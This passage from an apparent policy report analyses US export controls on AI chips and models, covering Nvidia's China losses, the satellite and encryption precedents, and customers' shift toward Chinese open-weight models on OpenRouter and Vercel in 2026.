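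The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after American companies made distillation harder. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. This is one unnamed person's account of one model, but it suggests that Z.ai relied on answers from American models enough to affect its schedule. As a partial substitute, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

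OpenAI and Anthropic built the safeguards that delayed Z.ai, and no export licence required them to. A company that sells hosted access has its own reasons to stop customers from copying its product.

### Did the controls help China catch up?

Some critics think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese laboratories to become more efficient. DW says China went from as much as five years behind to only a few months behind, and that the chip curbs led its companies to concentrate on "good enough" open models. Epoch's data don't support a drop that large, since the gap never exceeded 14 months after the start of 2023.

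However, Chinese laboratories have become more efficient. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests. But this comparison used developers' prices, which a subsidy or a thin profit margin can lower without any technical advance.

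A chip shortage would bring China closer to the frontier only if it led to efficiency gains that more than offset the lost computing. If the controls cut China's computing from a third of America's to a tenth, Chinese methods would have to become more than three times as efficient as they would have been without the controls just to make up for the loss. American laboratories could also copy many of the improvements, because Chinese developers publish much of their work. When both sides use a more efficient method, the side with more chips still has more computing to run it on.

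People who build Chinese models have mostly described the chip shortage as a handicap. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to using less computing power in training. Chinese executives have an interest in seeing the controls lifted, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat. The money Chinese companies have spent to get chips through smugglers and foreign data centres is stronger evidence, because that spending would make little sense if scarcity were helping them.

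In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure over both chips and distillation. The November rule on rented computing was too new to have caused much of the slowdown. Older controls, stricter safeguards and preparations for the new rule are more likely causes.

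The gap would therefore probably be smaller without the controls, but perhaps not by much. Chinese companies have less money than their American rivals and would have bought fewer chips in any case. If they would have had a third of America's computing power without the controls and have a fifth with them, the controls add a little over two months to the gap in the model above. If they have a tenth, the controls add about five months.

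Access to chips isn't enough to keep up. The French developer Mistral could buy Nvidia's best products, but Epoch scored its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, at about 135. R1, released four months earlier by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored 139. China's position depends on its engineers and investors as well as its chips.

The argument that controls backfire is more convincing over a longer period. Controls give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and give Beijing a reason to subsidise domestic factories. If these factories eventually make good chips in large numbers, China's computing capacity could grow faster than it would have under free trade. Huawei still makes too few chips for the current lag to confirm or rule out that possibility.

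### Evidence that would separate the two claims

The November rule is close to an experiment because it affects some Chinese laboratories more than others. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips abroad, while a company with large data centres in China has less to lose. If scarcity is a handicap, the laboratories that lose the most computing should fall behind the others from about the middle of 2027, once they have had time to train a new model without it. If scarcity drives progress, they should keep up or improve. Researchers can test this only if they know how much computing each laboratory had before and after the rule, which the companies rarely disclose.

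American safeguards against distillation became stricter at about the same time, which complicates the test. Researchers could partly separate their effect from that of a chip shortage by comparing progress across skills. Less distillation should slow progress most where American models answer freely, such as in ordinary coding, and much less where classifiers already blocked the answers. A chip shortage should slow progress in both areas.

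It would also help to compare how much computing power Chinese and American laboratories need to reach the same score on a private test. If Chinese laboratories consistently needed less, and American ones could not match them after reading their papers, the claim that scarcity made Chinese laboratories better would be much stronger. Researchers would first have to rule out distillation, which also reduces the computing power a laboratory needs.

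Beijing could provide another test by letting its companies buy as many H200s as Washington will license. If the lag then shrank after a training cycle or two, that would show the chip shortage had been holding China back, but if the lag stayed the same, the main limit was probably something else.

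## What export controls cost the industry they bind

A control that delays a rival by only a few months may still be worth having if it costs little. American companies lose the sales the government forbids, which may leave them less money for research. The customers they turn away may buy from a foreign competitor, which can spend the money on better products. Lost sales show up in company accounts within months, but a stronger competitor may take a decade to emerge, and by then so much else has changed that people argue about the cause.

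### Nvidia's losses in China

When the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks of the chip and few customers elsewhere wanted it. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

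Fortune (2025) reports that the charge would have been $5.5 billion if Nvidia had not reused some of the materials. Selling the chips elsewhere at a big discount might have taken sales from better Nvidia products. The company also forecast losing $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter. Adding the unshipped chips brings the total to $10.5 billion, about 12% of Nvidia's actual revenue over the two quarters.

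Nvidia recovered little of this money through later licences. It earned only about $60 million from H20s under the August 2025 licences. Nvidia (2026) told investors that the Chinese government had restricted those sales, and that it also restricted H200 sales in 2026, which led to a further $0.4 billion charge. Each H200 also had to go through the United States for inspection, where it incurred a 25% import tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers.

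Sales then picked up briefly. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Since August 2025, therefore, Nvidia has needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, and Beijing is responsible for some of its losses.

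Nvidia's total revenue grew enormously over the same years. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The annual figures come from Nvidia (2026), and those for the first half of fiscal 2027 come from the company's August report.

| US$ billion | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | First half of fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total revenue** | 60.9 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 177.8 |
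| **Revenue from customers based in China** | 12.3 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 12.4 |
| **Chinese customers' share** | 20% | 19% | 9% | 7% |
| **Research and development** | 8.7 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 13.4 |

In fiscal 2022, the last full year before the controls, Nvidia billed customers in China $7.1 billion, about 26% of its revenue. That figure is based on billing address, so it is only roughly comparable with the later figures. Sales to Chinese customers kept growing for two years under the controls because Nvidia could still sell them chips designed to stay below the limits. In fiscal 2026, sales to Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion, while sales to everyone else rose by $91 billion.

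Nvidia counts revenue as Chinese according to the location of the customer's headquarters, and warns in its *Segment Information* that the chips may end up somewhere else. A server maker based in Beijing counts as Chinese even if its servers go to Texas. Chinese customers also buy gaming chips that need no licence. This helps explain how revenue from them nearly doubled, to $7.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026, even as Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

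The year-on-year fall in sales also understates the loss, because Chinese demand for AI chips was growing. If Chinese customers had kept their 19% share in fiscal 2026, they would have bought about $47 billion of products, $27 billion more than they did. That estimate is probably too high, because American spending on AI grew faster than Chinese spending. Nvidia has also often been short of supply, so factory capacity that didn't go to Chinese orders could fill other customers' orders.

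The controls do not appear to have left Nvidia short of money for research. Its research budget more than doubled in two years. If it had earned that extra $27 billion and spent the usual 8.6% of it on research, the budget would have been another $2.3 billion, or about an eighth, larger. But Nvidia spent $40 billion buying back its own shares that year, so it could have afforded the extra research without any Chinese sales.

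The claim that export controls help competitors grow is harder to dismiss. Nvidia says its exclusion from China has helped rivals gain customers and developers, which puts them in a better position to challenge it worldwide. It also says some customers outside China now leave American chips out of their designs to avoid the paperwork and the risk of new rules. Nvidia has an incentive to tell regulators this, and its filing gives no figures for lost customers outside China. But its account of how rivals gain is plausible, because customers with software written for one company's chips find it easier to buy more of them.

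Nvidia's growth also depends on a boom that may not last. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. By July it had committed to $279 billion of future supply and manufacturing capacity. If demand in the rest of the world weakened, the loss of its Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more than it does now.

### Suppliers without a queue of customers

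Most exporters can't replace a lost customer as easily as Nvidia can. The best evidence on them comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with similar companies that the controls did not affect, looking at share prices, sales relationships, profits, jobs and loans.

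The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. In the revised version of the study, Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers struggled to find new buyers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' combined market value fell by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

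The $130 billion fall in market value reflects lower expected earnings over many years, not one year's lost sales, so it probably includes investors' fears of wider controls and Chinese retaliation. The declines in profits and employment are better evidence that the damage was real. They also suggest how lost sales could reduce research, since a company with lower profits and less credit has less to invest, although Nvidia avoided that problem.

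Nvidia differs from these suppliers mostly in how much demand it has from other buyers. When it loses a Chinese order, an American cloud company will often take up the production capacity. A firm that makes specialised parts for a Chinese telecoms company may have no replacement buyer. Averages across exporters therefore probably overstate the cost to Nvidia, while Nvidia's accounts understate the cost to smaller firms.

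Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geopolitical Risk*, found that affected suppliers' shares dropped immediately, and that mutual funds holding them had lower and more volatile returns. Fund managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China. If enough of them do this, raising money may become more expensive even for exporters whose products remain legal to sell.

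Trade statistics are less alarming. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled products to detailed customs codes and compared the fall in American exports to China with the fall elsewhere between 2017 and 2021. They found no evidence of the effect they expected from the controls. The two results are compatible because many controls in those years named particular Chinese companies, so a supplier could lose its main customer while exports of the same type of product held up. The data also end before the October 2022 chip rules.

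Forecasts of much larger losses usually assume much broader controls. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) estimated that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Long works for ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, and argues that the lost revenue would reduce research and employment. No American government has proposed stopping all chip sales to China, so the estimate is more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast.

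In the model, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain $62 billion of the lost sales, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. For ordinary chips, an American control that allies don't copy may therefore help allied competitors more than Chinese ones. The result applies poorly to AI processors, because no allied company makes a close substitute for Nvidia's best products.

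*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, examines when a country should impose controls without its allies. In the model, worse relations between the United States and China do not justify controls if the government cares only about what its citizens can consume, so the case for controls has to rest on national security. A supporter of chip controls could accept this, since hardly anyone defends them as a way to make Americans richer.

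### Satellites on the munitions list

Critics of chip controls often cite what happened to American satellite makers. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral, and the company's engineers helped investigate. Many in Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. The company later agreed to pay a $14 million fine, according to the law firm Milbank.

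Congress responded by taking the decision about satellite exports away from the president. Jurisdiction had already moved back and forth between the Commerce and State departments, according to The Space Review. From March 1999, all satellites and their parts were on the US Munitions List, and the State Department licensed their export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons. These rules covered a television satellite for a French broadcaster as well as one for China.

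American satellite manufacturers lost market share almost at once. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cited industry association figures showing that their share of the world market fell from 75% to 45% in nearly two years. The Space Review gives an average of 83% before the change and 50% afterwards. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cites 63% for 1996 to 1998. These starting points differ by as much as 20 percentage points, probably because some analysts count orders and others count revenue, so any single figure for the fall is somewhat uncertain.

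Nobody has convincingly separated the rule's effect from that of other causes. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported that worldwide revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. A shrinking market explains lower sales, but not why American companies got a smaller share of them. Other changes might explain the smaller share. European manufacturers had been merging into larger companies, and the euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between early 1999 and late 2000, which made their satellites cheaper.

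The evidence is stronger for some of the losses. *The Space Review* reports that after the change Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules and turned to European suppliers instead. A weak euro wouldn't explain such a complete switch. But China bought only a few satellites a year, so these orders can't account for most of the fall in market share. For other buyers, *Via Satellite* described a widespread belief that American satellites had become harder to buy. A French operator that expected months of licensing delays had good reason to order from a French factory, even if Washington would have approved the sale.

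By 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates was complaining that some European companies advertised satellites free of American export controls, and that this attracted scientists and engineers as well as customers. These satellites could contain no controlled American parts, so American component makers lost business along with American satellite makers.

The effect on research is less clear. The US government paid for much of the country's space research, which protected the largest manufacturers from a fall in foreign sales. Those companies also sold fighter jets and missiles and knew how to work under ITAR. A small parts maker with no defence business had neither advantage. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* reports that the large manufacturers adapted over time, but the American share of commercial orders stayed at about half or below.

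Reversing the policy took 15 years. In 2011 the State and Defense departments concluded in a preliminary report that communications satellites could, with conditions, come off the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite (2011). They sent Congress their final assessment the next year. The law repealing the 1999 restriction came in January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. The rules moved many commercial satellites back to Commerce's list, but the most sensitive ones stayed under ITAR, and sales to China remained prohibited.

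American companies now build most of the world's satellites, mainly because SpaceX makes thousands for its own internet network, so the recovery is poor evidence that the 2014 reform worked. The rule very probably caused part of the original decline, and the timing and the Chinese orders suggest a substantial part, but market share alone can't show how much.

### Encryption for foreigners

The export system that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court also covered ordinary commercial software. From 1992, American companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for almost everyone else.

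Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, which a computer can try one after another:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, far too many to search. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Foreign banks could see that they were buying a weaker product.

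The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented American computer makers, warned that export controls could cause losses of up to $60 billion by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, put the cost to the American economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. In its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council considered any estimate uncertain, but thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum for the market the controls affected.

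Much of the difference comes from what people count as losses. A bank that rejects a server because of its weak encryption may give another company the whole order, including hardware, software and maintenance. The industry included these whole orders in its estimates and assumed that the rules would stay in place while online commerce boomed. The government then relaxed the rules, so nobody can check whether the predictions would have come true.

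Foreign competitors did appear. The German company Brokat sold banks software that added strong encryption to exported American browsers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Foreign customers therefore had alternatives, but the count does not measure how many switched. Foreign specialists did not displace Microsoft or Cisco, which sold much more than encryption.

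Some of the research moved abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, set up an Australian business in 1999 and hired two well-known Australian programmers to write strong encryption. American export law had less power over software that Australians wrote in Australia. The company kept the revenue, but the United States lost some of the skilled work and much of its control over the product. Other companies kept the work at home and had engineers maintain a strong version of a program for Americans and a weak one for export, or gave everyone the weak version because a single version was cheaper to support.

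The National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit encryption easily, which has 65,536 times as many keys to search as 40-bit encryption. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent under $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government loosened the rules in stages, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

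The weak encryption outlived the rules that had required it. Many servers kept supporting export-grade keys for the sake of old browsers, and programmers forgot that the code was there. In 2015 researchers described an attack they called FREAK:

- An attacker intercepts a browser's first message to a website and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
- The server, still able to provide this, replies with a weak 512-bit key.
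- A bug makes the browser accept the key, although it never asked for one.
- The attacker breaks the key with about $100 of rented computing and can then read or alter the traffic.

More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's. Two related attacks, Logjam and DROWN, exploited other remnants of the export rules within about a year. None of the loss estimates from the 1990s included this harm, which affected Americans as well as foreigners.

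Nvidia warns that the chip tracking some members of Congress want, or mandatory shutdown features, could introduce security flaws, a risk to users that slowing a chip doesn't create. The proposals alone have already reduced trust in Nvidia somewhat. The Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers, though Nvidia denies there are any. Chinese regulators also made a preliminary finding in 2025 that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded products, which it had done to comply with American law.

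### When controls become expensive

Controls cost an industry more when its customers can buy something similar from another country. In 1999, European satellites were good enough to replace American ones, and anyone with a textbook and a competent programmer could produce strong encryption. For now, a buyer in Germany or Japan has no equally good alternative to American AI chips, and Huawei makes too few chips to export many. That could change in five or ten years if Chinese factories improve.

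Chinese open models are already substitutes for American ones, so a licence requirement for an ordinary American model could quickly drive customers away. A model with a unique capability is better protected, but given the measured lag, perhaps for less than a year.

Unclear or sudden rules add further costs. The H20 charge was so large partly because Nvidia had already built the chips and committed to buying more parts. With six months' notice, it could have used up much of that stock, but Chinese companies would have bought as many H20s as they could in that time. Some surprise was therefore necessary for the control to be effective. The long wait for a replacement for the Diffusion Rule is harder to defend on those grounds. In August 2026, 15 months after the government promised a replacement, Nvidia was still telling investors that the new rule's scope and timing were uncertain.

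The rules for models are less clear than those for chips. A chip designer can calculate whether a product exceeds the published limits on processing power, but an AI developer can't make the same check because the threshold is classified, and the most recent restriction arrived by letter on a Friday evening. An interruption in access to a model can harm customers the government never meant to restrict, although it doesn't leave the developer with unsold inventory to write off.

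How long a control lasts matters because foreign competitors need time to turn the orders American companies lose into better products. The satellite rule lasted long enough for foreign companies to design satellites without American parts, while the limits on mass-market encryption were mostly gone after eight years. The chip controls are now four years old and have no end date. Even if Washington lifted them, Beijing would probably keep promoting domestic chips, so Nvidia might not recover the whole Chinese market. The order against Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, too short a time for a foreign developer to build much with the money it gained.

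How easily a government can end a control depends on whether it was set by statute or by regulation. Congress had written the satellite restriction into law, so undoing it took another law, while officials could relax the encryption rules themselves. The chip rules are mostly regulations, so the administration can correct a mistake quickly but can also surprise the industry again. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, would have limited the administration's freedom to ease them. Such a law could give chip makers a more predictable rule, but they might wait as long as the satellite makers did for a bad rule to be repealed.

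## Whether customers move to foreign models

Critics of the June order say restricting American models gives the market to Chinese open-weight ones. Customers did move a lot of work to Chinese models in 2026. But the shift began months before the order, American companies took part in it heavily, and most of the money still went to American laboratories.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. It measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

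*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, found that Chinese open models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024. Their share averaged 13% over the year to November 2025 and approached 30% in some weeks.

But those are shares of all tokens, while the 61% figure covers only the most popular models. It also predates the order. Dataconomy reported it in February 2026 and noted that free promotions had inflated the volume of one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5.

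The choice of denominator makes a big difference. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November, six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens. The three American ones handled 19 trillion, and the whole platform handled 210 trillion:

Share of the top nine: 111 ÷ (111 + 19) ≈ 85%

Share of all tokens: 111 ÷ 210 ≈ 53%

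The 53% is a minimum, because less popular Chinese models handled some of the rest. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 73% of all tokens in the week of 9 November. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens. If that share held in the same week, Chinese open models handled roughly 61% of all tokens on the platform. The quoted figure was therefore too high for the whole platform when it first appeared, but it is now about right.

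### Tokens and money

OpenRouter handles only part of the market. In late 2025 it processed a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion, according to a16z. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that its figures leave out usage on model developers' own services and don't measure users or spending. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with a long contract. On the other hand, the figures leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers.

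Token counts also give much more weight to some kinds of work than others. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, send their earlier instructions and files back to the model at each step. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but 21% of requests.

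Prices differ even more. Fortune (2026) reports that a million input tokens cost $0.14 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5.00 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Suppose an insurer sends 900 million tokens of routine claims to V4 Flash and 100 million tokens of disputed claims to GPT-5.5. It pays DeepSeek $126 and OpenAI $500 for this input, so DeepSeek receives about 20% of the input spending for processing 90% of the input tokens.

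OpenRouter's totals are similar. Open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending. On those figures, customers spent about ten times as much per token on closed models as on open ones.

Use of closed models grew even as their share fell. In the first week of December 2025, they handled 69% of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 3.7 trillion. In late November 2026, they handled 22% of 250 trillion, or 55 trillion, which is about 15 times as many. Use of open models grew much faster.

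Large companies have been slower to adopt open models than OpenRouter's developers, but their use is now growing quickly. In a survey of chief information officers by a16z, which invests in AI companies, 78% said their companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. The survey seems to predate the order, so it can't show whether the order changed anyone's plans. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of business tokens on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The timing fits the critics' argument, but the figure includes American open models and doesn't measure spending.

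### Downloads and national models

Another measure is downloads, which *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted for about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated testing system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier.

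Derivatives are better evidence of commitment because someone had to adapt the model. Qwen was the base for 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22% of the year's research papers that relied on a single family of models, compared with 1.9% for Google's open Gemma models and 0.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

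None of this can be a reaction to export controls on American open models, because no such controls existed. A developer in Jakarta could download Meta's Llama as freely as Alibaba's Qwen. Meta lost its lead because Alibaba released more models, in more sizes, and improved them faster. Controls on closed models might push a customer towards open ones, but they don't explain why the customer then picks a Chinese open model over an American one.

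Some governments have made the same choice. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, as does K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates. Both adopted Qwen in 2025, well before the order. Other countries have started national or regional models. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, mentions Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February 2026, and several others in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

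Building a national model on Qwen makes a country less dependent on China than hosted access would make it on America. Singapore already has the weights, pays Alibaba nothing for them and could keep using them if Beijing objected. It does depend on Alibaba for the next version, because engineers who have spent a year adapting Qwen will find it easiest to adapt Qwen again. American companies lose a possible sale and some influence over how other countries build their systems, but most of the lost revenue doesn't go to Alibaba.

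### Before and after the June order

The June order offers a rough natural experiment. The best data come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway, like OpenRouter, passes requests from customers' applications to many models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) provides the August figures.

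| Open-weight models on Vercel, 2026 | April | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of tokens** | 11% | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| **Share of spending** | Under 4% | Under 4% | 8.6% | 14% |

By October the token share was above 70%, according to heise online (2026).

DeepSeek's share of tokens began rising before the order. It went from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). It gained about six more points in June and two or three in July, so it grew more slowly in the months when customers had most reason to be nervous about American models.

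Vercel's customers could use GLM-5.2 from 16 June, four days after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, and its daily volume grew about 50-fold by the end of the month. In its first full week, the number of customers grew much faster than the number of tokens. That would fit many companies trying it as a possible backup, but they might equally have been curious about a new model that cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

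The order didn't obviously hurt Anthropic. Its share of spending on Vercel fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about where it had been in April, and returned to 65% in July. Total spending was rising quickly, so spending on Anthropic's models still grew by about 19% in June and another 46% in July, according to Vercel's figures. The leading American laboratories together lost spending share in July, but most of that loss was Google's, and the order didn't apply to Google.

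Fable 5's daily volume recovered at once to its level before the order, and the model took 13% of all July spending. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, and Vercel concludes that "the customers were different". Vercel doesn't report how many of the original teams came back. The early users may have gone elsewhere, or few teams may have tried Fable 5 in the four days before the shutdown. If 100 teams tried it in June and all of them returned, nine in ten July users would still be new if 900 other teams joined them.

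Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they are a good group to check for departures. Their behaviour is evidence against a sudden move away from Anthropic, but it doesn't establish what foreign customers did, because Vercel doesn't separate them from American ones. The spending figures are also estimates based on list prices, not Anthropic's actual revenue.

The order did not deter investors for long, if at all. Bove notes that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, in its last funding round before the order, and had recently filed for a share offering when the order ended. The offering went ahead in November and set a record. Buyers knew that Washington had switched off the company's best model five months earlier, and evidently still expected the company to make a great deal of money, though they may have been counting mostly on American customers and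 on models released since.

The order was brief and left Anthropic's older models available, so customers could wait for it to end. A year-long ban on every frontier model would give foreign buyers time to rewrite their software and sign contracts with other suppliers, and we can learn little from these data about how many would.

### What allies and companies said

Several companies quickly used the order to advertise their products. Z.ai promised borderless access, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana released Fugu Ultra, which it marketed as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". These companies had something to sell, but they presumably thought customers were worried enough to respond.

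Some American critics agreed. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, calling the suspension an "own goal" for the United States.

Allied governments were more restrained. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI laboratories at the G7 summit in France shortly after the order, but according to RUSI they did not discuss it there. Around the same time, the European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that supports European open-source tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

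RUSI thinks the order will encourage more of this. The order can't have started it, since a legislative package takes much longer than a few days to prepare. After the tariffs of 2025, Europeans were already worried enough about American suppliers that Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European operations. The British and European plans suggest that governments that can afford it may try to build their own models before they turn to Chinese ones, whereas critics usually predict a move to Chinese models. Either choice would take business from American laboratories.

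### Price, hosting and control

American companies' choices help show why customers switch models, because export controls normally threaten foreign buyers more than domestic ones. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, reports that American companies on OpenRouter sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in March, before the US government had restricted any model by name.

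Another report on the same site, 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, retells a CNBC story and gives a lower peak of 46%. 许 writes that the share had stayed above 30% every week since 8 February, after averaging 11% over the previous 12 months. The reports may count companies or models differently, but both place the jump early in the year.

Price is the most common explanation. OpenRouter's analysts say Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, talked to CNBC about the effect on costs and expected to save millions of dollars within months. Only the timing makes the move look like an example for the critics, because the order came the same month.

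Aubakirova and colleagues' comparison of models on OpenRouter in 2025 seems to contradict this, because models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality, and many cheap models in 2025 weren't good enough for serious work. Chinese models improved enough during 2026 to run agents reliably, and agents use so many tokens that small differences in price add up. Vercel says customers first decide how capable a model a task needs, then choose on price among the models that qualify. That explains how DeepSeek could account for a quarter of Vercel's tokens in July while Anthropic accounted for most of the spending.

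Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that companies increasingly want cheaper systems that they can control and customise, and that this often means using Chinese models. A bank, for example, might want a model that nobody can change without notice. Switching to such a model also protects a company from an export order, so even a company that switched couldn't easily say how much US policy influenced its decision.

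American open models offer most of this protection too. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with what is typical for their size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the typical number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well below it. Customers who want a model they can keep will apparently take an American one if it is good enough, which supports the case for publishing more American open models.

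Customers can move to a Chinese model without paying a Chinese company. Once a developer publishes the weights, any hosting company can sell access, and several often compete to serve the same model on OpenRouter. If an American business uses DeepSeek on American servers with Nvidia chips, the American laboratory loses the sale, but most of the money stays in the United States.

### Will the best Chinese models stay open?

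The argument that customers will turn to Chinese open models depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best work. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have mostly done so. Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but sold earlier versions of its largest, Qwen Max, only as a hosted service.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 53.4, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the capability index that OpenRouter displayed in September 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 44.9 and Kimi K3 43.8. If Alibaba has kept Qwen3.8 Max closed like its predecessors, customers can't download the strongest Chinese model on that list.

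Other developers have a growing reason to follow Alibaba. According to Yicai Global, Chinese models lead in traffic, but their developers struggle to make money from it. In July, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 became the first open models to win significant volume on Vercel at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token. When customers will pay that much, a developer loses more if rival hosts use its own weights to undercut it.

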